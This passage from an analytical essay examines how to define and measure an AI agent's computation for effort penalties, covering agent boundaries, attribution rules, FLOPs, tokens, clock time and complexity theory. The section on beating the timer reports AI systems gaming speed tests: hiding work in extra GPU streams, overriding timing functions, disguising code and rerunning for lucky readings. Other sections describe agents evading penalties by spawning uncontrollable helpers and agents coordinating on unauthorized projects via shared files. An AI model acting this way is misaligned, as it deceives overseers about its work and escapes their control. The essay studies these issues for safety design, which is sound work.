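Some neuroscientists and philosophers have hoped to use the world's statistics to identify which part of it is the agent. They use the Markov blanket, which in a network of variables consists of a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the values in the blanket are known, the rest of the network provides no further information about the variable. In Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things persist, such a blanket is the boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

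*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) tests this on the knee-jerk reflex. A command from the patient's brain can make the spinal neurons fire, and so can a tap from the doctor's hammer. The command's Markov blanket includes the other direct causes of its effects, so the hammer counts as part of the patient's boundary. In a more detailed network, the hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal to the spine. Adding that signal moves the hammer outside the blanket, so the blanket depends on how finely the modeller describes the leg.

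Blankets are also too common to single out agents. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that researchers have applied the same mathematics to the Earth's climate and to the Watt governor, the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine. Defenders of the approach partly agree. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers the objection that some interesting systems have no blanket by arguing that essentially every system with enough variables has one. This supports the principle's claim to generality, but it also means that having a blanket can't distinguish agents from other systems. *The empire strikes back* (2021) disputes the charge that Friston's blankets differ from the original statistical ones, and recommends reading the theory as a useful way to model systems, which still leaves the modeller to choose the system.

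*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows blankets to move, so they can also bound things such as flames and organisms that exchange matter with their surroundings. That would help with an agent that drifts across the Game of Life or migrates between servers. But in a data centre, a single core, a chip and a whole rack would each have a blanket, and the statistics don't determine which blanket to use when counting the agent's computation. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a recent theory of agency, accordingly identifies an organization by other means and treats blankets as redescriptions of it.

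### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to search for one true boundary. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of those goals. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For instance, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. Similarly, we could say that a thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of keeping the room at 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, unless we adopt a principle that rules such goals out. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a formal definition of a reference frame to later work.

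*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) treats the boundary mathematically. It starts from a program that learns to play video games and shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. The program behaves identically either way, but the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable after each action in each situation, generally differs.

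Jiang's smallest example has one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another, each occurring half the time. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If the two situations belong to the environment, the prediction is wrong every time. If the boundary lies further in, so that the learner receives only one situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right. A standard theorem then guarantees the same learner, doing the same thing, an average reward of 0.5 under the inner boundary but only −0.5 under the outer one. Abel and colleagues report another of Jiang's propositions, which shows that the boundary can also change the optimal policy and the Bellman error, a measure of how badly an agent's value estimates at one step fit those at the next.

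Effort is easier to handle in one respect. Moving the boundary past the shrinking step reassigns that step's operations from the agent to the environment, but the total stays the same. A quantity can also be useful even if it depends on a frame of reference. Police can fine drivers for speeding because everyone has agreed to measure speed relative to the road. A designer who penalizes effort similarly needs an agreed boundary to measure it against.

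### The same prompt on either side of the line

Language models make this choice a practical one. A model often runs inside a controller, an ordinary program that writes a prompt, sends it to the model, tests the answer and decides whether to try again. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) shows that whether the work of writing the prompt counts as the system's own depends on where we draw the system's boundary. It counts if the system is the whole workflow, but if the system is the model alone, the prompt is outside input and the work behind it doesn't count. Sunehag proposes fixing the boundary before making any comparison.

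The gap grows when a model uses subagents, which are further copies of itself. Suppose the model plans the delivery round by starting ten subagents, one for each possible first stop. Each subagent tries all 362,880 orders of the remaining nine stops, which takes 3,991,679 additions and comparisons. The controller then picks the shortest of the ten results with nine more comparisons. The count for the route search, excluding the arithmetic that produces the models' text, is as follows.

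| What the boundary encloses | Additions and comparisons |
|---|---|
| The first model | 0 |
| The first model and the controller | 9 |
| The first model, the controller and the ten subagents | 39,916,799 |

The last figure is the brute-force total, as it should be, since the subagents have tried every order between them.

The same question applies to tools. If the model calls a route-finding library that uses dynamic programming, the 40,989 operations take place whether or not the library counts as part of the agent. Using the library avoids the work of writing the method again. A cache is harder to classify because it lets the system reuse one day's computation the next. If the controller saves today's route, the system becomes a lookup agent tomorrow, with an operation count close to zero under all three boundaries. The saved file is part of the system's state if the boundary encloses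 the whole project, and an outside resource if it encloses a single worker, as Sunehag notes of shared project storage generally.

Splitting a task among agents can increase the total computation while reducing the amount measured for each agent. In one of Sunehag's examples, a system must report whether two bits differ. A single process that has both bits needs five operations. Two components with one bit each need 13 if they have settled roles and 18 if they don't. Something similar seems to hold for language models. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's analysis of results that OpenAI published for groups of agents on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. Ord estimates that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about twice as many as four. If the agents shared the work equally, each of the sixteen used about a quarter as many tokens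 as the single agent. Penalizing each agent only for its own computation would therefore favor the group of sixteen, even though it uses about four times as much computation in total.

### Four rules for attribution

A penalty on an agent's computation must count the thinking it delegates to helpers and successors, or the agent will delegate all of it. But the penalty must not count all the thinking that people do after the agent has acted, since almost anything useful gives people something to think about. Designers could decide which computation belongs to the agent by where it happens, who controls it, what caused it or what it is for.

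| Rule | Covers a successor on another machine? | Leaves out later human thinking? | An easy way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No | Yes | Think somewhere else |
| Control | Only while control lasts | Mostly | Let the helper go |
| Cause | Yes | No | Stop others from thinking |
| Purpose | If it shares the goal | Mostly | Build a helper with another goal |

A location rule counts whatever runs on certain chips or under a certain account. It is the easiest rule to apply because it needs no theory of agency, and two engineers would get the same number from it. But an agent with internet access can avoid being fully counted by renting a server and running some of its computation there.

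Counting whatever the agent can start, stop or redirect includes the rented server and the ten subagents again. But the agent can then lower its total by giving up control. A successor that nobody could switch off, including the agent that built it, would add nothing to the total once it was running, and this is about the worst thing a safety measure could encourage. The definition also misses looser influence. Sunehag describes an incident, reported by OpenAI and outside investigators in August 2026, in which agents used shared files as message boards across hundreds of separate runs. Agents with their own tasks read the notes there and followed them, joining projects that nobody had authorized. The agent that wrote a note had prompted work in later runs, but that work would not count as its own because it had no control over those runs.

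A causal rule deals with both cases. It charges the agent for

(computation in the world, given what the agent did) − (computation in the world, had the agent done nothing).

The causal rule also counts the computation of everyone the agent influences. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Sunehag reports that a paper posted the next day presents a further result, obtained by using a language model to inspect the computer-checked version of the proof and build on it. The causal rule attributes the computation in that work, and in every seminar on the subject, to the original agents. The difference an agent makes can also be negative, which lowers its total. This seems harmless when the agent's answer saves a dispatcher an hour of planning, but the total also falls if the agent shuts down other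 people's computers.

Causes also overlap. Sunehag uses the cleanest form of the comparison, measuring a stored component's contribution by changing only that component. But if two copies of the saved route exist, deleting either one alone changes nothing, while deleting both makes the whole search necessary again. Similarly, if two agents would each have started a search had the other not done so, the causal rule assigns the search to neither.

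A purpose rule counts computation as the agent's if it serves the agent's goal, wherever it happens. The rule includes the computation of a successor with the same goal, but not that of the mathematician who reads the proof out of curiosity. It would need an explicit exemption for the dispatcher who also wants a short route. This rule best fits what a designer cares about, which is how much thinking goes into achieving the agent's goal, but it relies on the part of the frame that is hardest to pin down. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that wants only to make money. The sub-agent's computation serves the first agent's plan, but the sub-agent has its own goal, so either counting or excluding that computation is defensible.

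In practice a designer would probably combine rules. Operating systems already record which process started which, so a company could attribute to an agent every machine process that descends from its own, even those it no longer controls, and exclude people. This is the causal rule restricted to chains that somebody can log. It would have attributed all ten subagents to the first model. It would miss a helper on a machine that the company doesn't monitor, a message board that a later run happens to read, and a person whom the agent talks into doing the planning.

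### What a leaky charge is worth

Any real charge will have gaps like these, but it will still partly prevent agents from exploiting them, because an agent that settles for an early plan will probably miss the plans that avoid the charge.

The stopping problem, with its plans worth between 0 and 1, shows how much protection this gives. Suppose one plan in 500 hands the agent's future thinking to a helper whose thinking incurs no deduction. Such plans avoid large deductions later, so assume they are worth more than all the others. If each draw deducts 0.02 from the agent's score, the agent accepts the first plan worth at least 0.8. The chance that this is a helper plan is 0.002 divided by 0.2, or 1%. If draws deducted nothing, the agent would be certain to accept a helper plan.

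That is a large improvement for a single decision, but at 1% per step the agent has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps. Raising the penalty to 0.08 lowers the threshold to 0.6 and halves the risk per step, but the chance of escape over 100 steps is still 39%. To keep that chance below 1%, the designer would need to reduce the risk per step to about one in 10,000.

Each partial escape makes the next one more likely. Suppose a helper hides three quarters of the agent's thinking, so that the effective price falls from 0.02 to 0.005. The bar rises to 0.9, and the chance of accepting another helper plan doubles to 2%. A second helper of the same kind doubles it again, to 4%. An agent could therefore behave mildly for a long time and then change quickly, with little warning in its earlier behaviour.

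These figures also assume that the agent comes across helper plans only by chance. If training penalizes measured effort, the agent may learn to consider delegation first, because delegating lowers that measure. The protection helps most when the agent makes few decisions, or when its operators restart it from a clean copy before the risk builds up and can find and shut down any helper it left running.

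## Counting operations, tokens and clock time

A company that has decided whose computation to charge for also needs a way to measure it. The most readily available measures are arithmetic operations, tokens and clock time. Engineers use them to plan training runs, AI companies bill by the token, and legislators have written operation counts into law.

### Floating-point operations

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, as a string of digits plus an exponent that places the point. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers, usually an addition or a multiplication. The plural, FLOPs, is a count of operations, but chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second.

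For a neural network, the count follows from the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To generate one token, a language model multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about six. Two go on the same forward calculation. The network then works backwards from its error, with two operations per parameter to pass the error to the layer before and two more to find out how to adjust the parameter. With N parameters and T tokens,

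FLOPs to generate ≈ 2 × N × T,

FLOPs to train ≈ 6 × N × T.

A model with 10 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token and 2 × 10¹³ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Reading the question takes as many FLOPs per token as writing the answer. Training the model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, as many as are needed to write six billion such answers.

The searches in the delivery round are tiny next to these figures. Brute force takes 39.9 million operations, and this model performs about 500 times as many to write one token. If it thinks about the round for 1,000 tokens and then calls a route-finding tool, an exhaustive search of every order adds one part in 500,000 to the total. A penalty on the total would teach the model to write less, but would have almost no effect on how many orders the tool searched.

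### What a FLOP count leaves out

Two operations per parameter is only an approximation. A language model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes roughly

4 × (number of layers) × (width) × (number of earlier tokens)

operations, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. With 40 layers and a width of 4,500, which gives about 10 billion parameters, attention adds 4% to the cost of a token that follows 1,000 others. After 100,000 tokens it adds 7.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, more than three times the cost of everything else. Other designs cost less than the rule suggests. Many large models send each token through only a few of their many blocks, and for these N should include only the parameters that a token passes through.

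A formula also gives the operations that a calculation nominally needs, which may differ from those the chip performs. In *SOL-ExecBench*, the chip maker NVIDIA's test of AI-written programs, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) derive FLOP counts from the shapes of the arrays that a program multiplies. They acknowledge that this misses savings that depend on the values in the arrays, such as skipping repeated data. Chips also do work whose results are discarded. For example, a small model may speed up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead for a large model to check, and the large model does the full computation even for the drafted tokens it rejects.

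Numerical precision doesn't affect the count either. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, and so does multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes far more circuitry.

The largest omission is often the movement of data. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest time in which a chip could finish a job as

the larger of (FLOPs ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

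The NVIDIA chip they use, the B200, moves 8 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory. Suppose it performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs the 10-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.01 milliseconds, but fetching the 20 billion bytes of parameters takes 2.5 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. If the chip generates a token for each of 100 users at once, it can fetch each parameter once and use it 100 times. The arithmetic then takes 1 millisecond, which is still less than the fetching time, so the FLOP count rises a hundredfold while the total time stays at 2.5 milliseconds. This ignores the memory that each conversation needs for itself.

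Some computation involves no floating-point arithmetic. If the delivery distances are whole numbers of metres, all three agents can plan the round using only integer additions and comparisons, and each would then have a strict FLOP count of zero.

### Where the law draws the line

Despite these gaps, lawmakers chose operation counts to identify the most capable models. A developer can calculate the count before training begins, when there is not yet a model whose abilities can be tested.

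The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial data to train on. Developers may estimate it from the model's design, with the same six operations per parameter and token, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that peak in use. The guidelines also set 10²³ FLOPs as a rough minimum for a model to count as general-purpose. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally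 takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", so training in integer arithmetic counts too. It also adds later fine-tuning to the original run. The 10-billion-parameter model above, at 1.2 × 10²³, just passes the Commission's lower threshold and falls short of the systemic-risk threshold by a factor of 83. A model that used 500 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European systemic-risk threshold but below California's.

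Both thresholds count the computation used to make a model. Neither limits how long the finished model can run on a problem. A developer near a threshold can train a model less and run it for longer, and the legal count will fall even if the system's total computation rises.

### A token is not a fixed amount of computation

Tokens are the usual measure for a system that is already running. Companies price their models by the token, and a program that calls a model gets the count back along with the answer. Within a single model, the number of tokens tracks FLOPs fairly well as long as conversations stay short, but FLOPs per token differ between models. A token from a model that uses a trillion parameters takes 100 times as many FLOPs as one from a model that uses 10 billion, and a model that runs each token through the same layers several times takes more than two FLOPs per parameter. Models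 also cut text up differently, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens in one and 130 in another. Sunehag therefore treats tokens and money as practical stand-ins whose relation to the work done depends on the implementation.

A token count can leave the amount of computation very uncertain. OpenAI's agents found a proof about fluid flow in September 2026, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the effort at approximately 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI did not publish the model's size. If it used 100 billion parameters per token, writing those tokens took 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs, and if it used a trillion, ten times that. The true total would be higher, because these figures cover only writing. The agents also had to read the 2.7 million messages they sent one another, and they could run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. Partway through, OpenAI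 replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer, so the 130 billion tokens came from different models.

It is also unclear which tokens to count toward the proof. OpenAI's system used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. Some of the other 170 billion went to problems that led nowhere, but some helped with the proof. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also passed the most useful ideas from each group of agents to the others. Token counts alone can't determine whether to include the tokens used on the Euler problem.

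Money is no more precise a measure. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model less capable than the one that found the proof. At that rate the 130 billion would cost $6.5 million. But a public price includes the seller's margin, and it can change while the number of operations stays the same.

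An agent penalized for each token can lower its count in ways that have little to do with thinking less. It can use a tool. Asking a route finder to try every order takes a few dozen tokens, while working through even the dynamic-programming table in writing would take many thousands. It can also do more computation between tokens. Sunehag notes that a model may learn to carry out parts of a procedure inside its layers instead of writing them down. This would be bad for safety, because people can read the written reasoning, though it is not always faithful.

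### Hours on the clock

Clock time is the simplest measure to take, because anyone can time an agent from start to finish without opening the machine or knowing what it computes. The result depends as much on the equipment as on the agent. On a processor that performs a billion additions or comparisons a second, brute force plans the delivery round in 40 milliseconds and dynamic programming in 0.04. Ten such processors could divide the possible orderings among them and finish the brute-force search in about 4 milliseconds. The lookup agent takes almost no time if the stored route is in its own memory, but it is the slowest of the three if it has to fetch the route from a distant server over a network that takes 50 milliseconds.

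Other programs on the same machine also affect clock time. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast programs for GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and rewarded it for the programs' measured speed. They found that identical programs took noticeably different times. Sharing a GPU made the timings much noisier even when the chip looked nearly idle, and the program that ran second tended to benefit because the first had warmed up the chip. So they gave each test its own GPU, ran the new program and the reference program in random order for 30 minutes, sorted the results into seven groups, and took the median of the group averages. Even then they saw occasional false speedups and had to repeat the test on another chip. The speedup also depends on the type of chip. The programs their model wrote for NVIDIA's A100 ran on average 3.12 times as fast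 as the reference on that chip, 3.85 times as fast on an H100 and 2.38 times as fast on an H20.

Lin and colleagues go further to reduce variation in clock time. They fix the chip's speed at 1,500 megahertz, clear its fast memory before every run, run each program ten times to warm up, and then average 50 timed runs in each of three trials. These measures make clock time repeatable on one type of chip. They would be hard to apply to an agent working in the world, which shares its machines and waits for networks and people.

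Parallel work widens the gap between clock time and computation the most. OpenAI's agents found their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and checking it in the proof language Lean took another 17 hours. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. Multiplying 88 hours by 10,000 agents gives 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of running time for a single agent. This is an upper estimate because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the effort, so not all of them can have worked for the full 88 hours. As a rough check, 130 billion tokens over 880,000 hours is 41 tokens a second for each agent, which is plausible for an agent that writes almost without a pause. If the agents wrote at 80 tokens a second and spent the rest of the time waiting or reading, the writing alone took about 50 years of agent time.

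| Problem | Agents | Clock time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | about 5,000 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | about 88 hours | up to 880,000 |

The Navier–Stokes problem took less than twice as much clock time as the Euler problem, but up to 176 times as many agent-hours. An agent penalized only for elapsed time gains from recruiting 9,999 copies of itself, if it can, and from buying faster chips and pushing other users off the machine. A penalty meant to make the agent milder would therefore reward it for acquiring resources.

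### Beating the timer

An agent can also lower its measured time without computing any faster, and there is now a good deal of evidence that AI systems do this. Most of it comes from tasks in which an AI system writes a program and is scored on the program's speed. These tests time the program, not the system's own thinking, so the evidence applies only by analogy to a penalty on an agent's own computation. The analogy is fairly close, because in both cases a lower measurement earns a higher score.

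In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that it had asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast GPU program. o3's program searched the running scoring script for the answer the script had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait until the GPU has finished. METR found some form of cheating in 39 of o3's 128 attempts at a set of research tasks.

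Li and colleagues found the same weakness while training a model to write GPU programs. A GPU works through queues of jobs called streams, and a program can put a job in a stream and move on without waiting for the result. Their test recorded start and end times in the main stream only. The model learned to create extra streams and run the computation there, so the test recorded the end time while the computation was still running. Of the model's 250 programs, 82 did this, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues report that telling the model not to cheat was not enough, and that they had to change the test to record the end time only after every stream had finished.

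Once they had closed this and other loopholes, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median only 1.42. Some of the remaining speedup came from real ingenuity. One task was to multiply a matrix by another that has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program did the full multiplication, zeros included. The model's program just multiplied each row by the matching diagonal entry, and ran 64 times as fast. For matrices with 4,096 rows, this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 8,000. The running time fell by much less, presumably because the chip still has to read and write the matrices.

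In 2026, Lin and colleagues flagged 589 agent submissions to their benchmark, 14.5% of the total, for reducing their measured time in illegitimate ways. In 134 of them, the agent had overridden the timing functions, and in 100 it had hidden work from the timer. Another 259 lowered the numerical precision, which saves time but makes the answer less exact. Some programs computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a saved copy during timed runs. Others returned an object that looked like an answer but did the calculation only when the checking code compared it with the correct one. A few contained precompiled machine code disguised as text, so that a reviewer reading the source would find nothing wrong.

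Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview reports two further cases. In a test that scored how fast the model could make a training program run, Mythos Preview noticed that the program called one function outside the timed part. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, leaving only a lookup in the timed part. This made the program like the lookup agent in the delivery round, with the search done just before timing began. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores. In the second case, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a low reading. Its notes described this as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". The program's typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model used far more computation to record a new best of 7.473, which is 1.4% lower.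 If the noise follows a bell curve, a reading that far below the typical one, about two standard deviations, turns up in roughly one run in 44, so 160 runs have about a 97% chance of producing at least one.

Test designers have responded by protecting the timer from the programs being tested. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains that a timer watching only the main stream records little more than the time taken to launch a job, and it therefore runs the timing in a separate process that the tested program can't modify. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes timer protection in its specification and discards any run whose timing is no longer reliable. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects programs that alter timing functions, and treats its written instructions to the agent as guidance rather than enforcement. Lin and colleagues have a language model read every submission, then check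 the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run.

Lin and colleagues banned extra streams altogether, although programmers have legitimate uses for them. They also still have a person review any program that might become the new standard, because agents occasionally find new tricks. These measures are practical because each test is short and repeatable, and a rejected program does no harm. A designer who penalised an agent for thinking would have to protect the meter for as long as the agent ran.

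### Agents that paid for each decision

A penalty for computation can work as intended, at least in a small environment. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 46 Atari video games. The baseline was a standard game-playing network that reads the screen and picks an action every five frames, or 12 times a second. A second agent also chose whether to repeat each action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, and made no further decision until that time was up. It lost a fixed number of points for every decision, set for each game according to the baseline's average reward.

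The second agent learned to make 3.6 decisions a second on average, a saving of a factor of 3.4 according to Orenstein and colleagues. In Pong it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often once it had hit the ball away. In Breakout its decision rate halved within the first million decisions, while it still played too badly for thinking to be worthwhile, and rose again as its play improved. When Orenstein and colleagues varied the penalty for each decision from a tenth to ten times the standard amount, the agent made fewer decisions as the penalty rose. At the highest penalties its scores fell in Breakout and another game, Asterix, but hardly at all in Pong.

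Orenstein and colleagues chose to count decisions because clock time and energy depend on the hardware and software, whereas every decision runs the same network and so takes about the same number of FLOPs. The count is a good measure for their agent but would be a poor one for agents in general, because an agent that could also choose the size of its network might make fewer decisions and use more FLOPs on each.

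The agent could not have cheated, because it could only press a button and decide how long to hold it, and neither choice could affect the program that counted its decisions. The GPU agents could affect the timer because they wrote code that ran on the same machine, often in the same process. An embedded agent with access to its own server could also affect how its computation is measured.

The agent penalized for each decision used less than a third of the baseline's computation per second of play, yet it pursued its score more effectively in most games. It scored higher than the baseline in 75% of them, by as much as 487% in one, and its worst loss was 30%. The higher scores may be partly because both agents trained for 40 million decisions, and an agent that decides less often sees much more of the game over the same number of decisions.

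## How far a count depends on the machine and the algorithm

The number of steps an agent takes depends on both its machine and its algorithm. Computer scientists have proved limits on how much the machine matters. We can't always remove the dependence on the algorithm by measuring the effort that a task itself requires, because for some tasks no such quantity exists.

### The same algorithm on another machine

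In the 1980s Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas proposed the invariance thesis. As Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab (2021) state it in *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time*, all reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with polynomial overhead in time and constant-factor overhead in memory. Polynomial overhead means that if one machine takes t steps, another needs at most about tᵏ, for some fixed power k.

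The word "reasonable" has no agreed definition. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) observes that the literature often leaves it vague, and that theorists tend to reject any measure out of proportion to the time a physical machine would take. Sometimes showing that a measure is reasonable takes a proof. In the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that underlies many programming languages, a single step can copy a large expression many times, so it is not obvious that counting steps is reasonable. Biernacka and colleagues prove that counting steps is reasonable, up to a polynomial, for one family of evaluation strategies.

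The extended Church-Turing thesis suits theorists because it makes the class of problems solvable in polynomial time the same on every reasonable machine. But it allows differences in step count that are far too large for someone setting a budget. *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Dershowitz and Falkovich, 2012) relies on the fact that a Turing machine with several tapes can simulate a random-access machine in quadratic time. A random-access machine is an idealized ordinary computer that can reach any memory cell directly, while a Turing machine has to move along its tapes. A million steps on a random-access machine may therefore become a trillion on a Turing machine.

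An overhead that large can reverse a comparison between agents. Planning the delivery round took 40,989 operations with dynamic programming and 39.9 million with brute force. If moving to a Turing machine squared the count, dynamic programming would take 1.7 billion steps, about 42 times as many as brute force took on the original machine. Two agents' counts are comparable only if both come from the same kind of machine.

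### Making each step do more

Even among Turing machines, a step has no fixed size. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a result now called the linear speedup theorem. Suppose a Turing machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. Then for any constant c, however large, another machine with the same number of tapes solves it in at most

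f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

The second machine has a larger alphabet, the set of symbols that one square of tape can hold. If the first machine writes only 0s and 1s, the second can pack 60 of them into one symbol. In six steps it reads a packed square and its neighbours and writes what the first machine would have left there after 60 steps, so it runs ten times as fast. A job that took a million steps on an input of 1,000 symbols now takes at most 102,003. But the new machine needs at least 2⁶⁰ symbols, about a billion billion, and a rule for every possible combination. The theorem lowers the step count by making the machine more complex, so a designer who measures computation in steps has to fix the alphabet as well.

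A step count can also leave out work done on long numbers. Under unit cost, each arithmetic operation counts as one step, however many digits the numbers have. For addition the undercount is limited, because a sum is at most one binary digit longer than the larger of the numbers added. Multiplication, however, breaks the invariance thesis. If we start with 2 and square it 40 times, the result has about 1.1 trillion binary digits. A unit-cost machine counts 40 steps, while a Turing machine needs more than a trillion just to write the answer. Each further squaring adds one step to the unit-cost count and doubles the Turing machine's count, which therefore eventually exceeds any fixed power of the unit-cost count.

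Under unit cost, an agent on the delivery round could lower its count by giving each of the 3,628,800 orders its own 32-bit slot inside one long number and adding the next leg of every order at once. Ten additions would then replace 36,288,000, if we ignore the work of lining up the slots. Bit cost removes this gain because it counts every bit that an operation handles. Ten additions of 116-million-bit numbers come to about 1.16 billion bits, the same total as 36,288,000 additions of 32-bit numbers. Ryan Williams (2025) notes in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that random-access machines satisfy the quadratic bound when operations are counted by the length of the numbers they handle.

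An agent's budget depends on constant factors, which theorists have good reasons to ignore. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that careful code and specialized hardware can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude without changing its complexity class. In its routing example, researchers have found the shortest tour for up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Finding a nearly shortest route can take far less work than finding the shortest, which is another reason a designer can learn little from a problem's worst-case complexity about what an agent can achieve on a given budget.

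### Capping memory instead

A count of memory depends less on the machine. Williams notes that essentially any model can solve the same problems in a given amount of space, up to a constant factor, as long as we count every bit of storage. A memory cap would therefore be about equally strict on different machines, but it would do little to limit how long the agent thinks.

Williams's main theorem shows that if a multitape Turing machine decides a problem in t steps, some machine can decide it using about √(t log t) cells of memory. For a trillion steps, that is roughly six million cells, ignoring a constant factor. The best general bound before 2025 was about t/log t, or 25 billion cells. The simulation of the original machine divides its run into blocks of steps and recomputes the contents of earlier blocks when needed, instead of storing them. It relies on a procedure by James Cook and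 Ian Mertz that reuses the same memory at every level of this recomputation.

This method is impractical because recomputing the blocks takes exponentially long, and Williams could not extend the theorem to machines with unrestricted random access. But the theorem implies that some problems solvable in s cells require close to s² steps on any multitape machine, so a memory cap of a million cells still allows tasks that need roughly a trillion steps.

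A memory cap can increase the amount of computation. Brute force stores only the distances, the current order and the best order so far, while dynamic programming needs its table of 5,120 entries. If the cap were too small for the table, an agent would have to use brute force, which takes about 970 times as many operations.

### Does a task have a cost of its own?

A designer might try to avoid this dependence by counting the computation an agent's task requires, meaning the computation used by the best program for it. This makes sense only for a task with infinitely many inputs, such as finding the shortest delivery round for any number of stops and any distances. For a single round with fixed distances, the count isn't useful because the best program simply prints the answer.

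Manuel Blum studied the question in 1967 without choosing a machine. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, set out his approach. List all programs as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and let Φᵢ(n) be the cost of running program i on input n. Blum requires only two things of a cost measure:

1. Φᵢ(n) is defined exactly when program i halts on input n.
2. A single procedure can decide, for any i, n and m, whether Φᵢ(n) = m.

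The number of steps meets both axioms, because we can run the program for m steps and see whether it halts on the last one. The number of tape cells used also meets them, if we leave it undefined for programs that never halt. Giving every program a value of zero fails the first axiom. Giving a value of zero to programs that halt, and no value to the others, fails the second, because checking the value would require solving the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

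A FLOP count is not a proper measure by this standard. A program can loop forever on whole numbers without performing any floating-point operations. Giving that program a count of zero violates the first axiom, and leaving its count undefined violates the second, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that has performed no FLOPs so far will ever halt.

### A function with no best program

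Blum's speedup theorem holds for every measure that satisfies the axioms. Take any computable function R with R(x) > x, however fast it grows. Then there is a function f, computable on every input, such that for each program i that computes f, another program j also computes f and

R(Φⱼ(x)) ≤ Φᵢ(x) for all but finitely many x.

Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* gives an example of a problem for which any program with running time T can be replaced by another whose running time is at most proportional to the logarithm of T. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. The running time on a particular input never falls to zero, because each new program may be slower on some finite set of inputs, and that set can grow as the sequence continues.

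Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, describes the idea behind all the proofs. Here is how it works when R(x) = 2ˣ:

1. Number the programs from 0 and choose a function h that grows very fast, such as h(0) = 1, h(1) = 2, h(2) = 4, h(3) = 16, h(4) = 65,536, where each value is 2 to the power of the one before. On input x, give program i an allowance of h(x − i) steps. Programs early in the list get far more than later ones.
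2. Define f so that it contradicts fast programs. On input x, find the first program, among those numbered up to x, that finishes within its allowance and is not yet crossed off. Make f(x) different from that program's answer and cross the program off. If there is no such program, let f(x) be 0.
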